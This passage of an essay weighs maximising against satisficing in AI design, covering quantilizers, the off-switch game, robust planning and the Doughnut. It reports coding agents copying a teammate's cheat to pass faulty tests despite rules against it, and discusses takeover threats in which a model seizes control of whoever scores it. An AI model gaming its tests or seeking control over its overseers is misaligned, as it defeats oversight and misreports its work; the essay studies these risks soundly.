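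These results are good evidence that capable systems still pursue the score, but they don't rule out other causes. Agents often wrote that the team's record showed the approach was acceptable, so some may have read acceptance as a sign of what their users really wanted. The record also gave them a working method for cheating, which helps even when it is labelled "rejected". Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and gave the agents a task they couldn't pass honestly. Agents in ordinary use will less often have to choose between cheating and failing.

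The models also differed sharply. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, so current training does not inevitably produce score-seeking agents. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, so the result does not show that Anthropic has solved the problem.

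### From today's systems to far more capable ones

The harm in these cases has been limited, and people could usually correct it. If the argument against optimising a society is right, much more powerful systems would do much more harm. The computer scientist Stuart Russell briefly explained why in a 2014 comment for the website Edge. When a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those others.

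This can happen even if the neglected variable hardly matters to the objective. Suppose an AI system runs a factory that earns €1 million a day, and that pouring a tonne of waste into the river instead of treating it saves one cent. The river can carry away 1,000 tonnes a day. A system that maximises profit will pour in all 1,000 tonnes to save €10 a day. A human manager might not bother for such a small saving, or might think of the people downstream.

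Russell's "often" is justified because the theorems about omitted attributes hold only under certain conditions. A more capable system is more likely to meet those conditions, because if it can redesign the pumps, lobby the regulator or buy the land downstream, it can change more variables and faces fewer constraints.

Russell and those who share his view can predict a catastrophe from this only if they assume that the system really does maximise, that its objective stays fixed, and that nobody can stop it in time. Russell thinks developers can avoid a fixed objective by building systems that remain uncertain about what people want. But developers don't write an objective function for a modern language model in the way the factory example suggests. They train the model, and what it ends up aiming at is an open question.

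Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, thinks AI systems may come to pursue high scores. Forbes Australia reported in November 2026 that he had told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He worries that training rewards models for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. For a sufficiently capable model, the surest way to get a high score might be to take control of whoever does the scoring.

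Vaid's experiments fit the first half of this but give much less support to the second, since writing code to fool a test is very different from overpowering the people who set it. Christiano also has to assume that the tendency survives as developers train against it, that it extends from single tasks to long-term plans, and that systems will soon be able to carry out those plans. The three-year figure is one informed person's judgement, not a calculated result.

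### Whether a system that understands values will act on them

Heylighen, a Belgian researcher who treats reward hacking as related to Goodhart's law, thinks the whole extrapolation is mistaken. Heylighen makes two arguments, one stronger than the other.

Language models absorb human values along with human knowledge. They learn to continue texts that people wrote, and most published texts treat murder and theft as wrong. A model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory will consider machines, suppliers and new materials. It won't suggest using people as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. Each step in its plan has to fit a large body of common sense as well as serve the goal of making paperclips.

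This is a real difference from the hospital program, and it addresses the crudest version of the fear, but it is less reassuring about steps that sound reasonable. The power company's AI system in Marklund and colleagues' example prevents power cuts by loosening the safety limits on its equipment, and an engineer under pressure might well propose the same thing. What a model learns also depends on which human behaviour it learns from. The users in Epstein and colleagues' study had decent values and followed accounts that reflected them, but a system that learned from their replies would infer rather different values.

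Heylighen's second argument is that nobody could compute a realistic objective function. A chess game of 60 turns, with 30 possible moves at each, could follow about 4 × 10⁸⁸ different sequences. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers. The real world is far less orderly than chess or text. A system that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to prepare for hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, and for the ways its precautions might interfere with one another.

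The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Chess programs beat every human player while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible move sequences, and language models write good answers without comparing 10²⁰⁰⁰ of them. An AI system can do a great deal of damage with an imperfect plan if that plan works better than the efforts of those trying to stop it. In Simon's terms, a dangerous system could satisfice in how it searches and still have a goal that leaves out most of what people care about.

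Heylighen argues more convincingly that societies are hard to predict. Chess has fixed rules, whereas a society is an open system, and extra computing power may add little when the necessary information isn't available. This makes a flawless takeover plan less likely, but a confident planner can still be dangerous. New York's fire service and China's birth planners did harm partly because their predictions were wrong.

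Heylighen also concedes that forcing a language model to maximise one measure would encourage it to exploit loopholes at the expense of the values it had learned. Heylighen thinks only a misguided company would do this, and that it would also make the model less intelligent. Yet developers already train models heavily on tasks with automatic scores, such as passing software tests, because this makes them better at the work. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much of this training a model's learned values can withstand. Heylighen has to assume that the values survive it, while Christiano has to assume that they don't or that they never governed the model's behaviour.

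A system that understands a value may still not act on it. Vaid's agents had an explicit rule against cheating in their instructions, yet nearly all of them broke it once they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Similarly, a teacher who drills pupils for a test usually knows that there is more to education. A model that is trying to help can use its knowledge of people to fill the gaps in a badly written instruction. But greater understanding could also make things worse, because a model that optimises for a high score can use the same knowledge to work out what its graders will fail to check.

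Claude's record in Vaid's experiments is the best evidence for optimism, since it had the same instructions and opportunity to cheat as the other models and reported the fault every time. Nobody has yet established why. Heylighen's conclusion could still be right, even though the argument from computation fails, if something in Claude's training caused this behaviour and keeps working as tasks get longer and scores matter more. But Claude may have reported the fault only because this particular cheat was easy to recognise, in which case the result is weak evidence of how a system would behave if it could find cheats its developers have never seen.

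## Methods for aiming at good enough

One response to systems that push a score too far is to have them stop when the result is good enough. Public planners have tried this for longer than programmers, and both have found that keeping to a standard is harder than stating one.

### Plans that work in many futures

A water company choosing a plan for the next thirty years doesn't know how much rain will fall, and climate models give different forecasts. Under robust satisficing, the company sets standards and then picks the plan that meets them across the widest range of futures, rather than the plan that does best under the most likely forecast. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed a mathematical version of this idea, and RAND researchers developed a related method that uses many simulations.

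Suppose the company can take water from a river or recycle it. The river plan costs €50 million, plus €4 million for each percentage point of decline in rainfall, because the company then has to buy water elsewhere. Recycling costs €70 million, plus €1 million for each point. If the best forecast is a 5 per cent decline, the river plan is expected to cost €70 million and recycling €75 million, so a company that optimises for the forecast chooses the river. But suppose the company can afford at most €100 million. The river plan stays within that limit only if rainfall declines by 12.5 per cent or less, while recycling stays within it up to a decline of 30 per cent. A robust satisficer therefore chooses recycling, and pays €5 million more if the forecast is right.

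The choice depends heavily on the standard. If the company can afford only €75 million, the river plan is acceptable up to a decline of 6.25 per cent and recycling only up to 5 per cent, so the same rule now selects the river plan.

In a study published in 2010, Robert Lempert and David Groves of RAND applied the simulation method to the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing area east of Los Angeles. They ran the agency's existing plan through hundreds of possible futures. The plan became very expensive when rainfall fell sharply, climate change cut imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into local groundwater. Lempert and Groves then let the simulated agency monitor supply and demand and add new measures whenever it expected a shortage. This avoided many of the high-cost outcomes, and starting early on recycling and groundwater storage avoided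 more.

Much of the improvement therefore came from letting the agency change its plan. This is stronger evidence against fixing a plan in advance than for satisficing, since an optimiser could also revise its plan every few years.

Robust satisficing also involves some optimising, because it looks for the plan that gives acceptable results in the widest range of futures. To measure that range, analysts have to decide which futures to include. If they simulate 300 dry futures and 100 wet ones, a plan that works only in dry weather passes in three-quarters of them, even if nobody has said that dry weather is three times as likely. A plan also gets no credit for surviving something the analysts didn't think of. Even so, for a planner who doesn't trust any forecast, knowing when a plan fails is more useful than knowing its average cost.

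### The Doughnut

O'Neill and colleagues, who argue that AI should satisfice, want to apply thresholds to a whole economy. They use the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring is a set of social minimums, such as for health, education and energy, and its outer ring is a set of ecological limits, such as on climate change and water use. A society between the two rings uses enough resources to meet everyone's needs without doing too much damage to the planet. O'Neill and colleagues report that humanity exceeds seven of nine ecological limits, while billions of people can't meet their essential needs.

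Exceeding one threshold doesn't compensate for missing another, so better schools can't make up for a lack of clean water. O'Neill and colleagues add that satisficing means more than stopping once the minimums are met, because no single goal should be pursued to an extreme. But they don't explain how to choose between two policies that both meet every threshold.

This approach shows losses that a single total would hide. O'Neill and colleagues describe a hypothetical future in which AI improves health, education and access to energy and reduces pollution from fertilisers, but worsens unemployment, inequality and climate change and increases water use. GDP might rise throughout, so a government that tracked only GDP would miss these harms.

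They also propose legal caps on resource use, which would work even if every company kept maximising. Suppose a country's data centres use 100 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and new chips halve the energy needed for each calculation. If cheaper computing triples demand for computing, electricity use rises to 150 gigawatt-hours. Economists call this a rebound effect. With a cap of 100 gigawatt-hours, the country can still do twice as much computing as before, but no more. A tax on electricity would also reduce its use, though the government couldn't be sure by how much.

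Somebody has to set the thresholds. O'Neill and colleagues want communities to decide together what is enough, for instance through citizens' assemblies. Scientists can estimate how the risk of drought or flooding rises with temperature, but how much risk to accept is a value judgement. A global limit on emissions also has to be divided among countries, and people who agree on the total may still disagree about the shares. An equal share per person, for example, would require much larger cuts in the United States than in India.

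It may also be impossible to meet all the thresholds at once. In 2018, O'Neill and colleagues compared about 150 countries and found that none met its people's basic needs at a level of resource use that the whole world could sustain. They estimated that everyone could probably have enough food, sanitation and electricity within ecological limits. But giving everyone high life satisfaction would take two to six times the sustainable level of resources, unless societies became much better at turning resources into wellbeing.

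A government that can't meet every threshold needs a way to compare failures. Suppose the minimum income is €10 a day and the government has €5 a day to give away. It can lift five people from €9 to €10, or raise one person from €2 to €7. If it counts the people below the minimum, the first choice is better, because the second leaves that number unchanged. If it adds up how far everyone falls short, the two choices are equal. If it gives priority to the poorest, the second is better. Each of these rules is an objective, so the government has to choose an objective again whenever resources are too scarce for everybody to have enough.

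The Doughnut also leaves things out, such as privacy and the suffering of farm animals. Omissions should do less harm than under maximisation, because a council that needs only adequate clinics and schools may have money left for its river. But nothing requires the council to spend it there. If the standards are so high that they use up the whole budget, or if the government meets them as cheaply as possible, whatever the list omits is as much at risk as under maximisation.

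### Whether a satisficer stays one

A machine could also follow the threshold rule, and for some time this looked like a simple way to make a powerful AI system safe. A system told to make as many paperclips as possible might use up everything within reach, but one told to make nine would presumably stop at nine. Stuart Armstrong, who researches the risks of AI, challenged this idea in a short post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011).

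Armstrong's satisficer has done enough once the number of paperclips it expects to make reaches a target. With a target of nine, it can stop when it assigns a 90 per cent probability to having made ten. A maximiser with the same abilities would expect to make at least as many paperclips as the satisficer, because it always takes the option with the highest expected number. If the satisficer can rewrite its own program, it can therefore meet its target by turning itself into a maximiser, which may take less work than finding a detailed plan.

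One of the post's readers described a case in which a satisficer can reach her target only by becoming a maximiser or by committing in advance to act like one. Sally, whose target is nine paperclips, is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she is offered nine, and if she refuses those she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects an average of 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would refuse the nine and expect an average of nine, which meets her target.

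Armstrong concludes that, without very good rules to stop satisficers from becoming maximisers, we should assume they are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers. The argument doesn't quite establish this, because it shows only that becoming a maximiser is often acceptable to a satisficer, which has no reason to prefer it to another plan that also meets the target. The danger depends on which acceptable plan the system finds first. That isn't very reassuring for a system that writes software, since starting an optimiser may be one of the first plans it finds.

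Another possibility is to give the machine no credit for paperclips beyond the ninth. This prevents some reckless behaviour. A one in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips has an expected yield of ten, so it meets the satisficer's target, but it is almost worthless if only the first nine count. However, the machine still maximises its chance of having nine, so it might count its paperclips over and over, or get rid of anyone who could take one away.

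Satisficing becomes the same as optimising when the target is high enough. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) gives the general condition for an agent choosing among actions with different chances of success. For example, if an animal finds food 80 per cent of the time at one feeding ground and 60 per cent at another, any standard between those rates makes only the first ground acceptable, so the animal optimises by satisficing.

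### Drawing from trusted actions

The computer scientist Jessica Taylor proposed a different design, the quantilizer, which limits how unusual a system's choices can be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, explained the idea in an announcement, *New paper* (2015). The designer starts with a set of trusted actions, such as those a human would take in the same job, each with the probability that a human would take it. The quantilizer ranks these actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the top fraction q (the top tenth if q = 0.1), and picks one of those at random, in proportion to the original probabilities.

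Suppose fund managers are equally likely to use any of 1,000 investment plans. One would crash the market and cost other people €1 billion, and the other 999 would do no harm. Picking as the managers do causes €1 million of harm on average. If the dangerous plan is among the 100 most profitable, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks it one time in 100, which raises the average harm to €10 million. If it is the most profitable, a maximiser picks it every time and causes €1 billion of harm.

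The same reasoning gives a general limit. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted behaviour, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) the harm it does, which can't be less than zero. Because the quantilizer only removes actions and scales up the rest, it never makes any action more than 1/q times as likely:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Multiplying each side by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

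expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted behaviour

The expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of the trusted behaviour when q is 0.1, and at most 100 times when q is 0.01. The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful or why, which is a considerable advantage over the methods that require people to list everything they care about.

Quantilization also partly answers Armstrong's objection. If a human given a task would build a dangerous maximiser once in a million times, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so at most once in 100,000. But if the trusted behaviour comes from software engineers, who write optimising programs every day, that limit may not be low enough.

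A smaller q brings more benefit, but the limit on harm rises faster than the benefit does. If the plans' profits follow a bell curve, the top tenth average 1.75 standard deviations above a typical plan, and the top hundredth average 2.67. Cutting q from a tenth to a hundredth therefore raises the gain by about half and the limit on harm tenfold.

The limit also weakens when the system makes many choices in a row. Suppose an action is harmless unless somebody takes it five times running, and a human takes it one time in ten. A human will complete the harmful sequence about once in 100,000 attempts. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately, and rates that action highest, will complete the sequence every time. The designer can avoid this by applying the rule once to whole plans, but then needs to know how likely humans are to carry out each plan in full.

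Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested quantilization on three computer games with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a car started in a valley between two hills and had to reach a finish line on a hill, but it scored more the further right it was. A system trained to maximise the score stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line. In another, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball player could trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely.

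Quantilizers trained on recordings of human play did better than the maximiser at all three games, but imitating the humans worked slightly better than quantilizing in the car and pinball games. A quantilizer clearly beat imitation only in the hopping game, and it needed a q of 0.01 to do so. The best of these results came from a game in which Taylor's guarantee doesn't apply, because the flawed score could underrate good play as well as overrate bad play. Quantilizing therefore seems safer than maximising a bad score, but if the score is really bad, ignoring it and imitating people may work even better.

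No one has yet shown how to build a quantilizer at the scale of a modern language model, and Forethought, a research organisation, calls training one an open problem. Imitating typical human behaviour is also a poor way to find something that no human would try.

### Aiming for a range

Satisficers and quantilizers still treat more as better, even if they don't insist on the most. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, a team that includes the mathematician Jobst Heitzig, drop that assumption. Their agent receives a list of measures and a region of acceptable results. Someone who wants ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each could write

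oranges + apples = 10, and cost ≤ €10

The agent gets no credit for an eleventh apple, and it never combines the measures into one score.

The agent first works out which average results it can reach from each situation. At each step it can then choose nearly any action, provided it balances the effect. Suppose there is one measure, the agent needs an average of 10, and the action it has picked leads to an average of 14. It finds another action that leads to an average of 8, then takes the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, which gives an average of 14/3 + 16/3 = 10. Dima and colleagues prove that the agent always meets its target if that target is reachable from the start.

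Because many different plans meet the target, the agent can consider safety when choosing among them. The researchers' suggestions include avoiding situations in which the agent could cause disorder in its surroundings if it malfunctioned, and staying close to what people normally do. They recommend using such criteria to make safer actions more likely, but not maximising them, since a measure of safety can also leave things out.

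This design is harder to turn into a maximiser than Armstrong's satisficer, because building a paperclip maximiser would overshoot a target of between nine and eleven paperclips.

An average can hide large swings, though. An agent that has to keep an average of 100 doses of a medicine in a hospital could have none on half the days and 200 on the others. Dima and colleagues suggest favouring actions that make results less variable, but the basic guarantee doesn't require this. The guarantee also assumes that the agent knows every possible situation and the probability of each consequence of its actions, and never returns to a situation it has left. A society can't meet those conditions, although a board game can. Early experiments with a version that learns by trial and error look promising, though only with a single measure.

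### Staying unsure about the objective

Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell take a different approach, in which the machine still maximises but is uncertain about its objective. It tries to do what people want and treats their instructions and reactions as evidence of what they want, which gives it a reason to let them stop it. Russell and Hadfield-Menell set out this argument with Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

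Suppose an AI system that manages traffic could close a street to cars. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the change would make residents better off by 10 units and a 40 per cent chance that it would make them worse off by 10. Closing the street without asking gives an average result of 6 − 4 = 2, and doing nothing gives 0. If the system asks the residents, and they agree only when the change is good for them, the average result is 6. The system therefore does best by asking and accepting their answer, even if the answer is to switch it off.

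If residents give the wrong answer with probability e, however, asking yields an average of 6 − 10e, which is better than acting alone only if e is less than 0.4. A system that is 95 per cent confident the closure is good will ask only if residents are wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. The more confident the system is, the less it defers, and its confidence may come from extensive learning or from bad assumptions made by its designers. If those assumptions assign zero probability to people valuing quiet streets, no amount of evidence will change that.

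The same uncertainty can protect values that nobody thought to mention. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others treat a written objective as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In one of their examples, a robot that has learned to cross grass and dirt encounters lava, which its score doesn't cover because the designer hadn't expected any. An ordinary optimiser would walk straight across, but the uncertain robot takes into account that lava might be very bad and goes round it, even though the trip is longer.

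This approach answers the criticism of fixed objectives better than any threshold does, because the objective can change as people object. It doesn't settle whose objections should count. The residents of one street may want traffic sent down the next one, and a machine that combines everyone's preferences needs a social welfare function.

### Systems that are easily satisfied

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests training AI systems to value additional resources less the more they have. Such a system would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it turned out to have bad goals, people could offer it a modest but reliable payment, and it might prefer that to a rebellion that would probably fail. It is still a maximiser, but like a satisficer it gains little by going beyond a certain point.

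How quickly an AI system's interest in more money declines strongly affects which gambles it will take. A system that values money by its square root prefers a certain $40 to a 50 per cent chance of $100, because √40 is 6.3 and half of √100 is only 5. But it also prefers a 1 per cent chance of $1 trillion (worth 10,000 on this scale) to a certain $10 million (worth about 3,200), so it might still gamble on taking over. To prevent that, the value it places on money has to level off almost completely as the amount grows. Training on small gambles wouldn't necessarily make this happen. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) examines how far risk aversion extends to situations unlike those in training.

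### Whether language models keep a balance

These methods are mostly designs for machines that nobody has built. It would help to know whether existing language models can keep to a target just by being told to. Heylighen, who doubts that AI systems will pursue runaway goals, follows the cyberneticist Ross Ashby in describing achieving a goal as keeping many connected variables within limits, as a body does with its temperature and blood sugar.

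*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small language models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, on such tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps per task. Both models usually succeeded at the simplest task, which was to keep one quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down.

Both models sometimes failed badly when they had to keep two quantities near 100. They could add to either quantity at each step but couldn't reduce it, so the right response to a high level was to add nothing and wait. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both close to the target for about 40 steps. It then began adding to the second quantity, which was already high enough and finished 227 units above the target. In another run it added 20 units, then 25, then 30, and was adding 325 at a time by the end. The second quantity finished 10,978 above the target, while the first was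 only 3 above.

Another task rewarded the models for collecting two things. Each extra unit of either was worth less than the one before, so the best strategy was to collect both equally. Claude 3.5 Haiku began evenly but soon spent all ten units of effort per step on the first, and ended with 1,076 of one and 154 of the other. A reminder to balance the two improved the results but did not eliminate the failures. In one run with the reminder, GPT-4o mini ended with 125 of one and 1,105 of the other.

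Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway optimiser. They suggest that training may have taught the models to add up their goals, in which case neglecting one goal need not lower the total. The numbers fit this explanation, since 1,076 and 154 add up to 1,230, the same total the model would have collected by dividing its effort equally.

Another of their explanations is that the models were continuing a pattern in their own earlier answers. This seems at least as likely for the run in which the additions grew by five each time, which looks more like counting than like trying to get more of something. The difference matters for more capable systems because slipping into a pattern may become less common as models pay closer attention to instructions, whereas a model that has learned to maximise may only get better at it. Either way, the results count against assuming that a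 system without drives of its own can't take a task far beyond what was asked.

They published selected runs rather than overall failure rates, so it isn't clear how often the worst failures happen. Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than those of late 2026. Vaid's recent experiments on cheating tested far stronger systems, but the task was to pass a test rather than maintain a balance.

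### What stopping early costs

A company that settles for good enough may lose customers to rivals that don't. Suppose several firms each use AI to choose among 1,000 business plans whose profits follow a bell curve. A firm that quantilizes with q = 0.1, picking at random from the top 10% of plans, can expect a plan 1.75 standard deviations better than average, while a firm that always takes the best can expect 3.2. The gap is smaller if the predictions contain errors, but it rarely disappears. The second firm risks causing harm, but that harm may fall mainly on other people, so the firm won't necessarily become less competitive.

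A limit that applies to everyone avoids this problem, because a firm loses nothing by stopping where its rivals also have to stop. That is why O'Neill and colleagues want governments to treat AI as a global commons, and they discuss developing it in an international institution like the physics laboratory CERN. If one country capped its data centres alone, the computing might just move abroad. But international limits are slow to negotiate and hard to enforce, and each government has a reason to hope the others will comply first.

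Another objection, which would apply even if nobody had any competitors, is that settling for a good outcome could permanently rule out a far better one. *The Governance Problem and the "Pretty Good" X-Risk* (Stein-Perlman, 2021) describes a hypothetical bargain called Earthly Utopia. Civilisation would last for ten billion years on Earth, and nearly everyone would have a better life than anybody has had so far, but people could never use anything from outside the solar system. Stein-Perlman thinks that nearly any group of people today would accept, and that wiser versions of them would probably see the bargain as the greatest catastrophe ever. An existential risk (x-risk) is usually a risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and on this view Earthly Utopia is an example of the second.

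The argument depends on value growing roughly in proportion to the number of good lives. If people could make a billion planets as good as the Earth would be under this bargain, accepting it would give up all but a billionth of the possible value. But by the same arithmetic, a one-in-a-million chance of a billion such planets is worth 1,000 planets on average, so someone maximising expected value would give up a guaranteed utopia for a gamble that would almost certainly fail. Anyone who thinks that would be reckless has to reject either adding up the value of good lives in this way or being indifferent to risk.

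Stein-Perlman has since marked the post as no longer endorsed. One reader doubted that people would settle for Earthly Utopia, because people often imagine the future in space.

Even if we accept its premises, the argument doesn't favour maximising anything now. Stein-Perlman recommended delaying the final decision while people thought for a long time, with the help of AI, about what would be best. This is close to Simon's advice to leave future generations as many options as possible. The bargain gives up so much because nobody can ever change it. A society can aim for good enough this century and let its descendants aim higher without giving up the other planets.

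A cautious approach takes longer, which matters to people alive now. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year. If a cautious AI system took five years longer than a reckless one to find a way to eradicate it, about three million people could die in the meantime. Waiting might still be the right choice if the reckless system had even a small chance of causing a much larger disaster, but the people harmed by the delay would mostly not be the ones who chose it.
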